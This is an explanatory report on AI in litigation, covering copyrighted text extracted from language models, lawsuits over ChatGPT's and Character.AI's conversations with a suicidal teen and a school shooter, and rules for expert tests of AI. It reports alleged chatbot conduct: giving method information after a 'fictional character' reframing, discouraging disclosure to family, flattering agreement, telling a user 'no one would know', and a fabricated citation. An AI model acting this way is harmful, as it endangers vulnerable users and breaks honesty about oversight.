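Each row describes a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the table does not show which company's model is most prone to copying. Harry Potter is also an extreme case, since most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. As a check, the researchers tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and failed.

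A failed extraction can show that one method did not work on one model, but it is weak evidence that the text is missing from the model's weights. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the rest of the book may still have been in its weights. It sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one. It also produced no passage of *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count, although the book authors' expert in the OpenAI litigation got 1,899 consecutive words of that novel from OpenAI's models.

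Who is liable may depend on how hard it is to get a copy out of the model. Cooper and colleagues argue that the case against a developer is stronger if a simple prompt is enough, as it was for GEMA, and weaker if the user had to work hard.

### Memorisation or good prediction?

A successful extraction can mislead too. If an expert pastes a paragraph into the prompt and tells the model to repeat it, an exact copy shows only that the model follows instructions. Short passages pose a less obvious problem, because a good model can sometimes guess them without having been trained on them.

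Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often a model reproduces text it was not trained on. They tested OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and 5,000 from entries written later. When they asked for the next 10 tokens, the model got 7.5 per cent of the training passages exactly right and about 1.8 per cent of the later ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore good prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74 per cent and 0.04 per cent, and the second figure came from a single passage that was in the training data after all.

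The researchers compared each book with a later one by the same author, published after the model was trained. They took the probability of the most probable passage in the later book as the limit of what prediction alone could achieve, and counted any passage in the earlier book that exceeded it as memorised. For Llama 3.1, the limit was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this test the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 31.3 per cent of Coates's book, but almost nothing of a fourth author's thriller, *Killer Instinct*. The comparison depends on how well the two books match, and the researchers first had to remove quotations from older works that were probably in the model's training data.

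Much of this memorised text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing. At a thousand attempts a second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, the researchers could expect to recover only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

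### Getty Images v. Stability AI: a model without stored photographs

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Developers train this kind of model by adding random noise to images and having it learn to remove the noise, using the captions as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step to fit the user's prompt, without looking anything up in the training images. According to Farmaki, a legal academic, the judge accepted expert evidence that the weights encode statistical patterns and not stored images.

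That description is accurate for most training images, but it does not rule out exceptions. Suppose a model has 4 billion bytes of weights and was trained on 2 billion images. That is an average of two bytes per image, far too few to store a photograph. But 1,000 photographs of 100,000 bytes each would take up only 2.5 per cent of the weights. The experts for both sides agreed that a model can reproduce some training images because of overfitting (learning particular examples too closely). According to Mishcon de Reya, they thought the most likely cause was duplicate images in the training data.

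Getty's most visible evidence was its watermarks, the faint logos it prints across unlicensed pictures. Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability* reports that some of Stable Diffusion's images included versions of them. According to Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025), the judge found that some generated watermarks were identical to those of iStock, a Getty subsidiary, but found only one infringing example of Getty's own. Getty therefore won a small part of its trade mark claim.

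A generated watermark is good evidence that the developer used Getty's pictures, but poor evidence that the model stored any one of them. The same logo appears on a huge number of photographs, so a model can learn it without memorising the picture underneath. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama could reproduce the standard copyright notice in a novel published after its training, because so many other books contain the same words.

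By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its two most direct copyright claims. It accepted there was no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It dropped its claim over copied photographs in the outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. Getty still claimed that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", the model.

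Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs. The judge, Joanna Smith (2025), called Getty's argument "entirely misconceived" in her ruling of November 4. She accepted that exposure to the photographs had altered the weights during training, but held that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

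She accepted much of the rest of Getty's case. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she noted evidence that Stability had trained on Getty's works, and held that offering the weights for download in the UK counted as importing them. She also held that Stability would have had reason to know the model was an infringing copy if it had been one, partly because its staff had discussed the Getty watermarks. But Getty did not establish that the model stored its works, and it had not run the kind of test that might have proved this for particular photographs.

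### What the courts disagreed about

The factual question is whether a particular model has memorised a particular work. GEMA showed that the model had, Getty did not try to show this, and the authors suing Meta showed it only for short passages. These results are compatible because even a single model can contain one book and almost nothing of another.

The legal question is whether weights that can regenerate a work count as a copy of it. The Munich court held that they do, even though the text exists only as probabilities. Smith's statement that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" supports the opposite answer, but nobody had shown that the model she was describing contained a photograph. She did not have to decide what would follow if a British claimant could make a model reproduce one. Hogan Lovells lists an appeal in the Getty case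 as pending. The Munich ruling was also under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

A compressed file is the most natural comparison for the Munich court's view. Like a model, it contains no readable sentences, yet a program can recover the text from it. The comparison is weaker when a model returns a passage only occasionally. A compressed file gives back the same text every time, whereas Llama might need two attempts to produce one page of *The Da Vinci Code* and longer than the age of the universe to produce another. A court might say that the same model contains an eighth of the novel if it counts only what people could realistically extract, or two-thirds if it counts everything the model has memorised.

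Whether a model contains the works it was trained on matters most for models that anyone can download, because if it does, each download could be another unauthorised copy. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume a million downloads of Llama 3.1. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, and courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. But authors might struggle to bring such claims as a group, because each would have to show that the model had memorised their own book.

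## ChatGPT and Character.AI death cases: reading the conversations

When someone dies after months of talking to a chatbot, the conversations are usually the main evidence. Lawyers in these cases study one known person's history from beginning to end, whereas the newspapers' experts searched 20 million de-identified chats for copied text. Adam Raine's parents say his conversations show that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide at 16, while OpenAI says they show that ChatGPT did not cause it. Parts of the chats that preceded a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have been public since December 8, 2026. An earlier lawsuit against Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, ended in a settlement. None of these cases has produced a finding about what caused a death.

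### What a conversation record contains

A user's account usually contains the text and images from both sides of the conversation. The company may also have the version of the model that wrote each reply, the hidden instructions it received, details about the user saved from earlier chats, and the output of its classifiers. A classifier is a separate program that estimates how likely a message or image is to involve something like violence or self-harm. A high score has an effect only if the company has chosen a response to it, such as blocking the reply or sending the conversation to a member of staff. An expert who wants to know why nobody intervened therefore needs the company's thresholds and its reviewers' notes as well as the scores.

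The order of the messages also matters, because a chatbot receives the earlier part of a conversation along with each new message. A reply that looks inexplicable on its own may follow from many earlier messages. Reading in order can show that a model refused a request on the first day and granted it in the third month, though the user's messages normally change over that time too and may explain the difference.

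### Raine v. OpenAI: from homework to the last night

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their son Adam's death. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), quotes at length from chats they found on his devices. The parents selected the quotations, and the claims about what they mean are allegations.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness and numbness. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know he could commit suicide, and ChatGPT replied that many anxious people took comfort in such thoughts. From January 2025, his parents allege, ChatGPT gave him information about methods. In March it told him that what he described sounded like "active suicidal ideation". Between March 22 and April 4 he told it about four suicide attempts. During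 those two weeks it advised him not to open up to his mother for now. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so someone would stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. Early on April 11, hours before he died, he sent a photograph of his preparations, and ChatGPT answered his technical questions about them.

The same complaint shows that ChatGPT's safeguards sometimes worked. ChatGPT told Adam that an overdose he had taken was extremely dangerous, and it advised medical attention for his injuries. The Raines accept that it responded to several openly suicidal messages by suggesting he reach out for help, but they object that it then continued the conversation. In one exchange they quote, it first resisted a question about methods, then answered after Adam said he was creating a fictional character. The Raines quote the harmful answer but only summarize the earlier response, in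 a bracketed note saying that ChatGPT resisted and provided crisis resources.

The complaint also gives two dates for one of the most serious exchanges, in which ChatGPT offered to help Adam write a farewell letter. The introduction places it five days before his death, but the detailed account places it on April 10, the day before he died. The timestamps in the original record should show which is right.

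### Counting the flags

The Raines rely heavily on numbers that they attribute to OpenAI's own systems:

| Alleged measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Adam's messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages scoring over 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages scoring over 90% | 23 |
| Self-harm score of his last photograph | 0% |

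ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, but that ratio doesn't measure how much it encouraged him. Its replies were probably longer than his messages, and a chatbot that recommended a suicide prevention line in every answer would also have a high count.

According to the Raines, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. But Adam was also using ChatGPT far more, eventually exchanging over 650 messages a day with it. If that rate lasted a week and he wrote half the messages, 20 flags would be about 0.9 per cent of what he wrote. An expert would need the weekly message totals to find out whether his messages had become more alarming as well as more numerous.

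It is also unclear when the scores were calculated. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's crisis in real time, but they filed the complaint before discovery, when they would not normally have had the company's internal logs. They name the Moderation API, a classifier that OpenAI offers to outside developers, so their lawyers could have run his saved messages through it after his death. In that case the scores would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not that the company had the results while Adam was alive. OpenAI's logs from those months could show whether it had them.

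The Raines add that OpenAI says the classifier is up to 99.8 per cent accurate at detecting self-harm content. Accuracy can be misleading when such content is rare. If one message in 1,000 concerned self-harm, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate. A court would learn more from the share of dangerous messages the classifier catches and the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake.

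The score of zero for the last photograph may be the most revealing number in the complaint. A classifier that examines a picture by itself may find only ordinary household objects, but ChatGPT also had the text, and its reply discussed what Adam was planning and mentioned a date he had given earlier. The model therefore had the relevant information when it replied. A stricter threshold would not have flagged an image that scored zero. OpenAI would have needed a safeguard that took the conversation into account, and the Raines allege that it had the technology for one.

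### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's answer, filed on November 25, 2025, stated that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a "full reading" of his chats showed ChatGPT had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also cited what he had told ChatGPT, including that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. His parents' complaint supports this, quoting him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But an existing illness does not rule out a further cause, and someone already at risk may be easier to harm.

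The figure of 100 could be correct and nearly everything the Raines allege could still be true. One reply can contain both a helpline number and dangerous information, so both sides can count the same reply in their favour. Even if ChatGPT had answered 99 per cent of the 377 flagged messages safely, it would still have given about four unsafe answers. But the flags do not show that it handled any of those messages badly. To judge how ChatGPT behaved at the decisive moments, an expert would have to examine each one and compare what Adam had just written, how ChatGPT replied and what he did next.

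The Raines cite one piece of evidence that long conversations were a general weakness of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. In a report OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, and 73.5 per cent when it was a longer dialogue. The drop fits the theory that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. It would be stronger evidence if the two tests had used equally difficult requests, since harder requests could also lower the score.

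OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company wanted to limit how much sensitive material became public. A December 2025 update adds that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. OpenAI's privacy concern is reasonable, especially as the chats describe the family's life at home, but outsiders can't assess a claim about the full transcripts without being able to read them.

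The San Francisco court where the Raines sued now has 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The press had reported no verdict in any of them by early December 2026.

### The model's written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The Raines allege that the version in force when OpenAI released GPT-4o contained contradictory instructions. The model was to refuse requests about self-harm and provide crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users to clarify their intent. The Raines blame the contradiction on a rushed launch, alleging that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately loosened the rules, first in May 2024,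 when it replaced an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with one to stay in the conversation, and again in February 2025.

Written rules are good evidence of what a company intended, but OpenAI uses them to guide training, and the trained model may not follow them. The Raines allege that the rules required ChatGPT to assume innocent intent at each new interaction and ignore what had gone before, yet in the chats they quote, it referred to Adam's earlier plans on the last night. In March it had also invited him to explain whether he was asking for fiction or for personal reasons, which is close to the clarifying question the rules allegedly forbade. An expert would need the training data or experiments on the model to show that a particular rule produced a particular reply.

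A change in the rules in February 2025 would fall in the middle of Adam's conversations, so an expert could compare the replies before and after it. But he was asking more dangerous questions by then, so a fair comparison would have to use similar messages from each period.

The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it released in late April 2025, two weeks after Adam died. The admission shows that the company could make its model too agreeable without noticing, but it is weak evidence about the version Adam used.

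The Raines also draw on the copyright litigation, citing the transcript of a June 2025 hearing at which OpenAI explained how it trains its models to withhold certain answers. They argue that a company able to block requests for song lyrics could have stopped conversations about suicide. This suggests that a safer design was technically possible, but it leaves open whether ending the conversation would have been safer for Adam, because cutting off someone in crisis has its own risks.

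### Tumbler Ridge: a warning that staff reviewed

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. People who were present have filed more than thirty complaints against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). When the province sued in September 2026, its attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

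The Raines have to argue about what OpenAI could have detected, but in this case, according to one of the lawsuits, OpenAI's automated systems did flag the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025, eight months before the attack (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). OpenAI closed the account but did not alert the police. She opened another on the same device, and the company says it discovered this second account only after the shooting.

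The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rejected two internal recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police. OpenAI says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", the standard it used for referrals, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The plaintiffs also claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, another executive, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved (Claims Journal (2026)). The conversations cannot settle this, but emails, reviewers' notes and depositions could show who read the flagged messages, what they recommended, and so what OpenAI knew.

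### The order against blanket sealing

On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations out of the public record. OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation, Canadian privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US statute that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found none of these sufficient. Neither the police nor the province had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it. Corley called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already made many of the exchanges public.

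OpenAI lost its argument under the Stored Communications Act because it had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT or that OpenAI could not itself consent to disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The Act allows disclosure if a message's recipient consents, and someone who writes to ChatGPT is arguably writing to OpenAI. Corley ruled only that OpenAI had failed to make its case, so another company, or OpenAI with better evidence, might still persuade a court that the Act protects chatbot conversations.

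She allowed narrow redactions of practical guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and of references to living third parties. The plaintiffs had also asked her to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She declined because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, including when she asked for violent sexual fantasies.

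The order unsealed the amended complaints, which quote the chats, but not the whole record. The province had by then attached the complete logs to its complaint. Corley gave the parties seven days to confer about those logs and 14 days to file a motion on what should stay sealed. For now, the public has mostly passages that the plaintiffs chose.

### What the published chats show

In spring 2025 the shooter told ChatGPT that she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack. It replied that having violent thoughts without meaning to act on them is more common than most people realise. She answered that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them. In a later exchange about a possible attack on a shopping mall, ChatGPT told her it would not call the police and added, "You could tell me anything and no one would know." Johnson (2026) describes both exchanges in *‘Barbie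 with a body count’*.

If the quotations are accurate and complete, they are strong evidence that the model failed to respond properly to explicit threats, but poor evidence about OpenAI's monitoring, because a chatbot's statements about its own supervision can be wrong. OpenAI's systems did flag the shooter's first account, and staff reviewed it. ChatGPT also wrote to her that companies like OpenAI are "legally obligated" to report credible threats. That statement is evidence of what she read but not of what the law requires, and OpenAI's lawyers argue that the company had no duty to warn the police.

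According to NPR, the plaintiffs say the attacker asked ChatGPT more than 100 questions about explosives and weapon modifications between June 2025 and the attack, and allege that it treated them as routine. They also allege that ChatGPT wrote scenes resembling the attack, congratulated her on getting around the ban and told her that an attack would make her famous.

OpenAI responded with a motion to dismiss, and an unredacted version became public on December 7. In it, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and reports that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. As in *Raine*, these totals mean little without the number of dangerous requests. If the shooter made 2,000, ChatGPT refused about 90 per cent of them, but if she made 9,000, it refused only about 20 per cent. The refusal total also gives a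 refusal to write an explicit story the same weight as a refusal to explain a weapon. A refusal provides little protection if she reworded the request and got an answer a minute later, so an expert would have to group repeated attempts to get the same information and check how each group ended.

The two sides disagree about whether updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to obtain. OpenAI says the shooter complained about the new version after several cautious answers and said she would switch to another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). This is evidence that she, at least, found the new version more restrictive. It is weaker evidence about the messages she continued to send, and the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT advised her on the timing of the attack less than three hours before it began.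 If she did use another company's chatbot, those conversations might matter too.

OpenAI argues that it does not have the duty a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, and that ChatGPT's users have a constitutional right to receive information. Corley could accept either argument without deciding how well the safeguards worked, so the ruling on the motion may not depend on either side's count. OpenAI has also argued that courts elsewhere are better placed to hear the cases.

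### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. She also sued its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself that February at 14, after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots, including one that played a character from *Game of Thrones*.

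In the last exchange quoted in Garcia's complaint, Sewell asked the chatbot what it would think if he came home to it right away, and it urged him to. Neither message mentions death. A keyword count like the one in *Raine* would miss the exchange, and a classifier given only those two messages might miss it too. A reader who knew that he had earlier discussed suicide with the same chatbot would interpret the exchange very differently. Even then, a psychiatrist could disagree with Garcia's lawyers about what he meant by home and how he understood the answer.

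In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no jury decided whether the conversations had contributed to Sewell's death.

### What would have happened otherwise?

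The Raines must show that a defect in ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death. The defect need not have been the only cause, but under California law it is not a substantial factor if he would have died in the same way without it. The conversations show what he read and wrote, but they cannot show what he would have done if the replies had been different.

Much of the evidence doesn't establish whether ChatGPT made Adam's condition worse. The number of flagged messages would have risen if it had, but also if his condition had deteriorated for other reasons and he had turned to ChatGPT more often as a result. According to his parents, by March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it, often past 2 a.m. Those hours could have deprived him of sleep and company, or he could already have been awake and alone.

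Some passages are stronger evidence of causation than others. OpenAI can argue that Adam could have found information about methods elsewhere. That argument is harder to make about the exchange in which he wanted to leave a sign for someone to find, because he described an alternative himself and ChatGPT advised against it. He might not have left the sign, and his family might not have understood it. But the exchange gives a jury a specific piece of advice to consider, which the counts of 377 flags and 100 referrals cannot provide.

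Neither side in *Raine* or the Tumbler Ridge cases appears to have published an expert report yet. A psychiatrist could reconstruct Adam's last months from medical and school records, other messages and interviews with people who knew him. The parents' case would be stronger if his attempts closely followed particular replies and no other crisis explained them. Evidence that his condition had followed the same course before he began to confide in ChatGPT would help OpenAI. A psychiatrist could also explain how clinicians respond to someone who describes a suicide plan, and whether ending a conversation tends to help. Any conclusion about ChatGPT's effect on Adam would still be a judgement about one person, since nobody can observe what would have happened to him without it.

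An expert in software design could run experiments on the model if OpenAI had preserved the version Adam used, with its settings and saved memories. The expert could give it Adam's entire history up to a decisive message and generate 200 replies, because a single reply might be due to chance. Suppose 60 of the replies were dangerous. The expert could then repeat the test with a rule that took account of earlier suicidal messages. If only two replies were dangerous this time, the rate would have fallen from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, which would be good evidence that the design caused the reply and that OpenAI could have prevented it. The expert would also have to test the rule on other conversations, to see how often it interrupted a novelist or someone worried about a friend. Even a perfect result would not show how Adam would have responded to a different reply.

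In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the alleged failure to alert the police raises a longer chain of questions. Officers had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, so the plaintiffs argue that they might have taken a report from OpenAI seriously. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that the police would have investigated, a 50 per cent chance that they would then have found and removed her weapons, and a 60 per cent chance that this would have stopped her. The probability that a report would have prevented the attack would be:

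0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

That is well below the 50 per cent that plaintiffs in a civil case usually have to exceed, although each step on its own looks at least as likely as not. If every step were 90 per cent likely, the result would be 73 per cent. Police records and testimony about how officers handle such reports would help establish these figures more than any further analysis of the chats.

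## What courts demand of an expert's test of an AI system

Before a jury can hear from an expert who has sent thousands of prompts to a chatbot, the judge must find the expert's method reliable. Reliability depends largely on whether the other side can check the work. Few judges have ruled on an experiment with a party's own AI system, though Judge Bloom partly excluded Tesla's tests of rival cars. Most of the relevant rulings from 2024 and 2025 concern experts who used an AI tool for part of their work. Some of these experts could not explain or justify the tool's results, and an expert who tests ChatGPT could fail for the same reason.

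### What the other side needs to repeat a test

Neither Rule 702 nor the federal rule on expert reports lists what an expert must record about an AI experiment. But a report has to contain the facts or data behind the expert's opinions, and for an experiment these include how the expert ran it. To repeat the pharmacy expert's test, which rated 20 of 500 answers (4 per cent) dangerous, the company's expert would need these records:

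| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and date of each run | The company may have changed the model since |
| Temperature, hidden instructions, web search on or off | Each can change the answers |
| Full prompts, with any earlier messages | The reply depends on the whole conversation |
| Number of runs for each prompt | A single answer may be due to chance |
| Every output, including the harmless ones | The rate of dangerous answers depends on both |
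| Rule for calling an answer dangerous | Two experts may judge the same answer differently |

A second expert who follows the record exactly will still get somewhat different results, because the chatbot's answers vary. If the first expert found 20 dangerous answers in 500 and the company's expert found 12, the gap would be about 1.4 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. If the company's expert found only four, the gap would be 3.3 standard deviations, and the experts would have to look for a difference in the set-up, such as a newer model or a missing hidden instruction.

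An expert can inflate the rate of dangerous answers by leaving out some of the harmless ones. Suppose the true rate is 4 per cent and the expert runs 20 batches of 50 questions. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one batch will contain five or more dangerous answers. An expert who reports only that batch can truthfully say that at least 10 per cent of its answers were dangerous. OpenAI makes a similar complaint about the failed attempts missing from the Times's Exhibit J.

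### Tools that the expert cannot explain

In *In re Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over the management of a trust, an expert used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to cross-check his calculation of damages. He could not remember what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked, according to *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025). The judge used three court computers to ask Copilot the same question about the investment and got three answers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000. The answers differed by only 0.3 per cent, but the expert had given the court no evidence of how accurate Copilot usually was. The court found his damages calculations untrustworthy.

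In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a patent case, a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert because of how he used two software tools. He could not explain how the first, Derwent, had scored the importance of the patents. It particularly concerned the judge that Derwent's machine learning had apparently named the wrong owner for the patents. The expert did understand the second tool, IPlytics, but he gave equal weight to each of its inputs, such as the number of inventors, without showing how they related to a patent's value. The second criticism is more demanding because even an expert who fully understands a tool must show that it measures what is at issue in the case.

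Both criticisms could apply to an expert who uses one AI model to grade another's answers, which is tempting when there are too many answers for people to read. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are dangerous. A grading model that correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will flag 288 in all, so the expert will report a rate of 2.9 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent. The expert could measure both kinds of error by having people check a random sample of the grader's decisions, including answers it did not flag. Without such a check, the court would have no known error rate for the method.

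### False citations

Other experts have run into trouble for using a chatbot to help write their testimony. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a challenge to Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, the state's expert drafted his declaration with GPT-4o. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for another. The state asked to correct the errors, but the judge refused and excluded the expert's testimony entirely.

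The court in *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025) was more lenient. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over its use of song lyrics, and an Anthropic employee submitted a declaration about how large a sample of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, the company should have to hand over. She had used Claude to format her citations, and it produced a false one. Anthropic said a manual check had missed the mistake. The judge doubted that explanation but struck only the paragraph containing the citation, because its link led to a real article. Dyer and colleagues report that the judge also said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration.

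A false citation doesn't make a statistical argument wrong, so the sample size Anthropic proposed could still have been sensible. But a judge can check a citation in a few minutes and may need another expert to check the statistics, so a careless citation is a reasonable ground for examining the statistics more closely.

### The Connecticut order on an expert's prompts

The next dispute is over whether an expert must show the other side the prompts she gave an AI tool. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell and other companies over a petroleum storage terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert on the history of climate science, Naomi Oreskes, and her research assistant used a commercial AI tool to find potentially relevant documents among those the companies had produced. Her report disclosed this and gave some search terms, according to Mayer Brown's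 *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026), but Shell also wanted the prompts.

On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ruled for Shell. He held that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery" and that Oreskes's methodology included how she had narrowed down the documents. The two sides had agreed to protect experts' notes, drafts and communications, but he did not think the agreement clearly covered prompts. The foundation said Oreskes had used search terms and no prompts. Farrish saw reason to doubt this because her assistant had used the word "prompts" in a sworn declaration. He ordered the foundation to disclose any prompts or swear that none existed, and warned of sanctions if that proved false, according to the law firm Dechert.

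The choice of documents can shape an expert's conclusions before she reads anything. Suppose a company's files contain 500 documents suggesting that it ignored a risk and 500 suggesting that it took the risk seriously. A prompt for evidence of neglect might find 90 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. The expert would then read 450 documents on one side and 150 on the other, and might honestly conclude that the files were three to one against the company. If the other side had the prompt, it could rerun the search and look at what the search had missed.

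The foundation objected that Farrish had applied the broad relevance test for ordinary discovery instead of the narrower rule for experts, and that the prompts did not exist. Shell replied that AI is not entitled to "special, unwritten discovery rules" (eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can’t Delay* (2026)). Farrish had issued the order in a short docket entry with no written opinion, according to ACEDS, an association of electronic-discovery specialists. On June 3 the district court put the order on hold. Judge Vernon Oliver will review it, according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. The objection was still pending in mid-June.

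Mayer Brown considers the order's legal basis weak and expects the order to encourage demands for long chat histories that nobody had a reason to save. That concern is fair when an expert uses a chatbot for preliminary research. It applies less when the expert is testing a chatbot, because the prompts are the experiment and no one can assess the results without them.

### A report written to a conclusion

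An expert's ChatGPT prompts became public in a Texas lawsuit against the manufacturer 3M. The case concerns a 2020 explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston that killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Homeowners allege, among other things, that 3M failed to service the factory's gas detectors properly. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reports that 3M's expert, Jason Autenrieth, asked ChatGPT to help him write "an exceptional expert witness report" that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT produced more than 80 per cent of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

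The prompts show that the expert gave ChatGPT the conclusion and asked it for supporting arguments. They do not prove that 3M was at fault. A federal investigation traced the leak to a worn and badly fitted welding hose, and an honest expert might also have cleared the company. An expert could likewise bias a test of an AI system by starting from the conclusion, for example by asking a chatbot to devise questions that would make a rival product look dangerous. The report might describe those questions as typical of what customers ask, and only the prompts would reveal how the expert had chosen them.

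### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, including those who rely on AI. It is less clear what happens when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert. A police officer could run a face-recognition program and tell the jury about the match without knowing how the program works, and the defence could cross-examine only the officer.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 would require "machine-generated evidence" to meet Rule 702's reliability tests if a party offered it without an expert and Rule 702 would have applied to the same conclusion from a human witness. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

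The rule would probably not apply to most of the chatbot answers in the copyright and suicide cases, because the plaintiffs offer those answers as examples of what ChatGPT did and don't ask the jury to accept them as true. The self-harm scores in *Raine* are different, because a score of 90 per cent is in effect an opinion about a message. If Adam's parents offered the scores, without an expert, to show how dangerous his messages were, the rule would arguably require them to prove that the classifier was reliable.

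The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought that "machine-generated" was too broad, since it might cover emails or data copied from a phone, and that the exemption for simple instruments was too vague. One witness objected to judging machines by wording written for human experts, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026).

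The Justice Department, which cast the only vote against publishing the rule, wrote that it was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist". It argued that existing rules already let judges deal with AI evidence. Federal defenders told the committee that the problem already existed. They distinguished software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from AI that analyses the contents to infer who knows whom.

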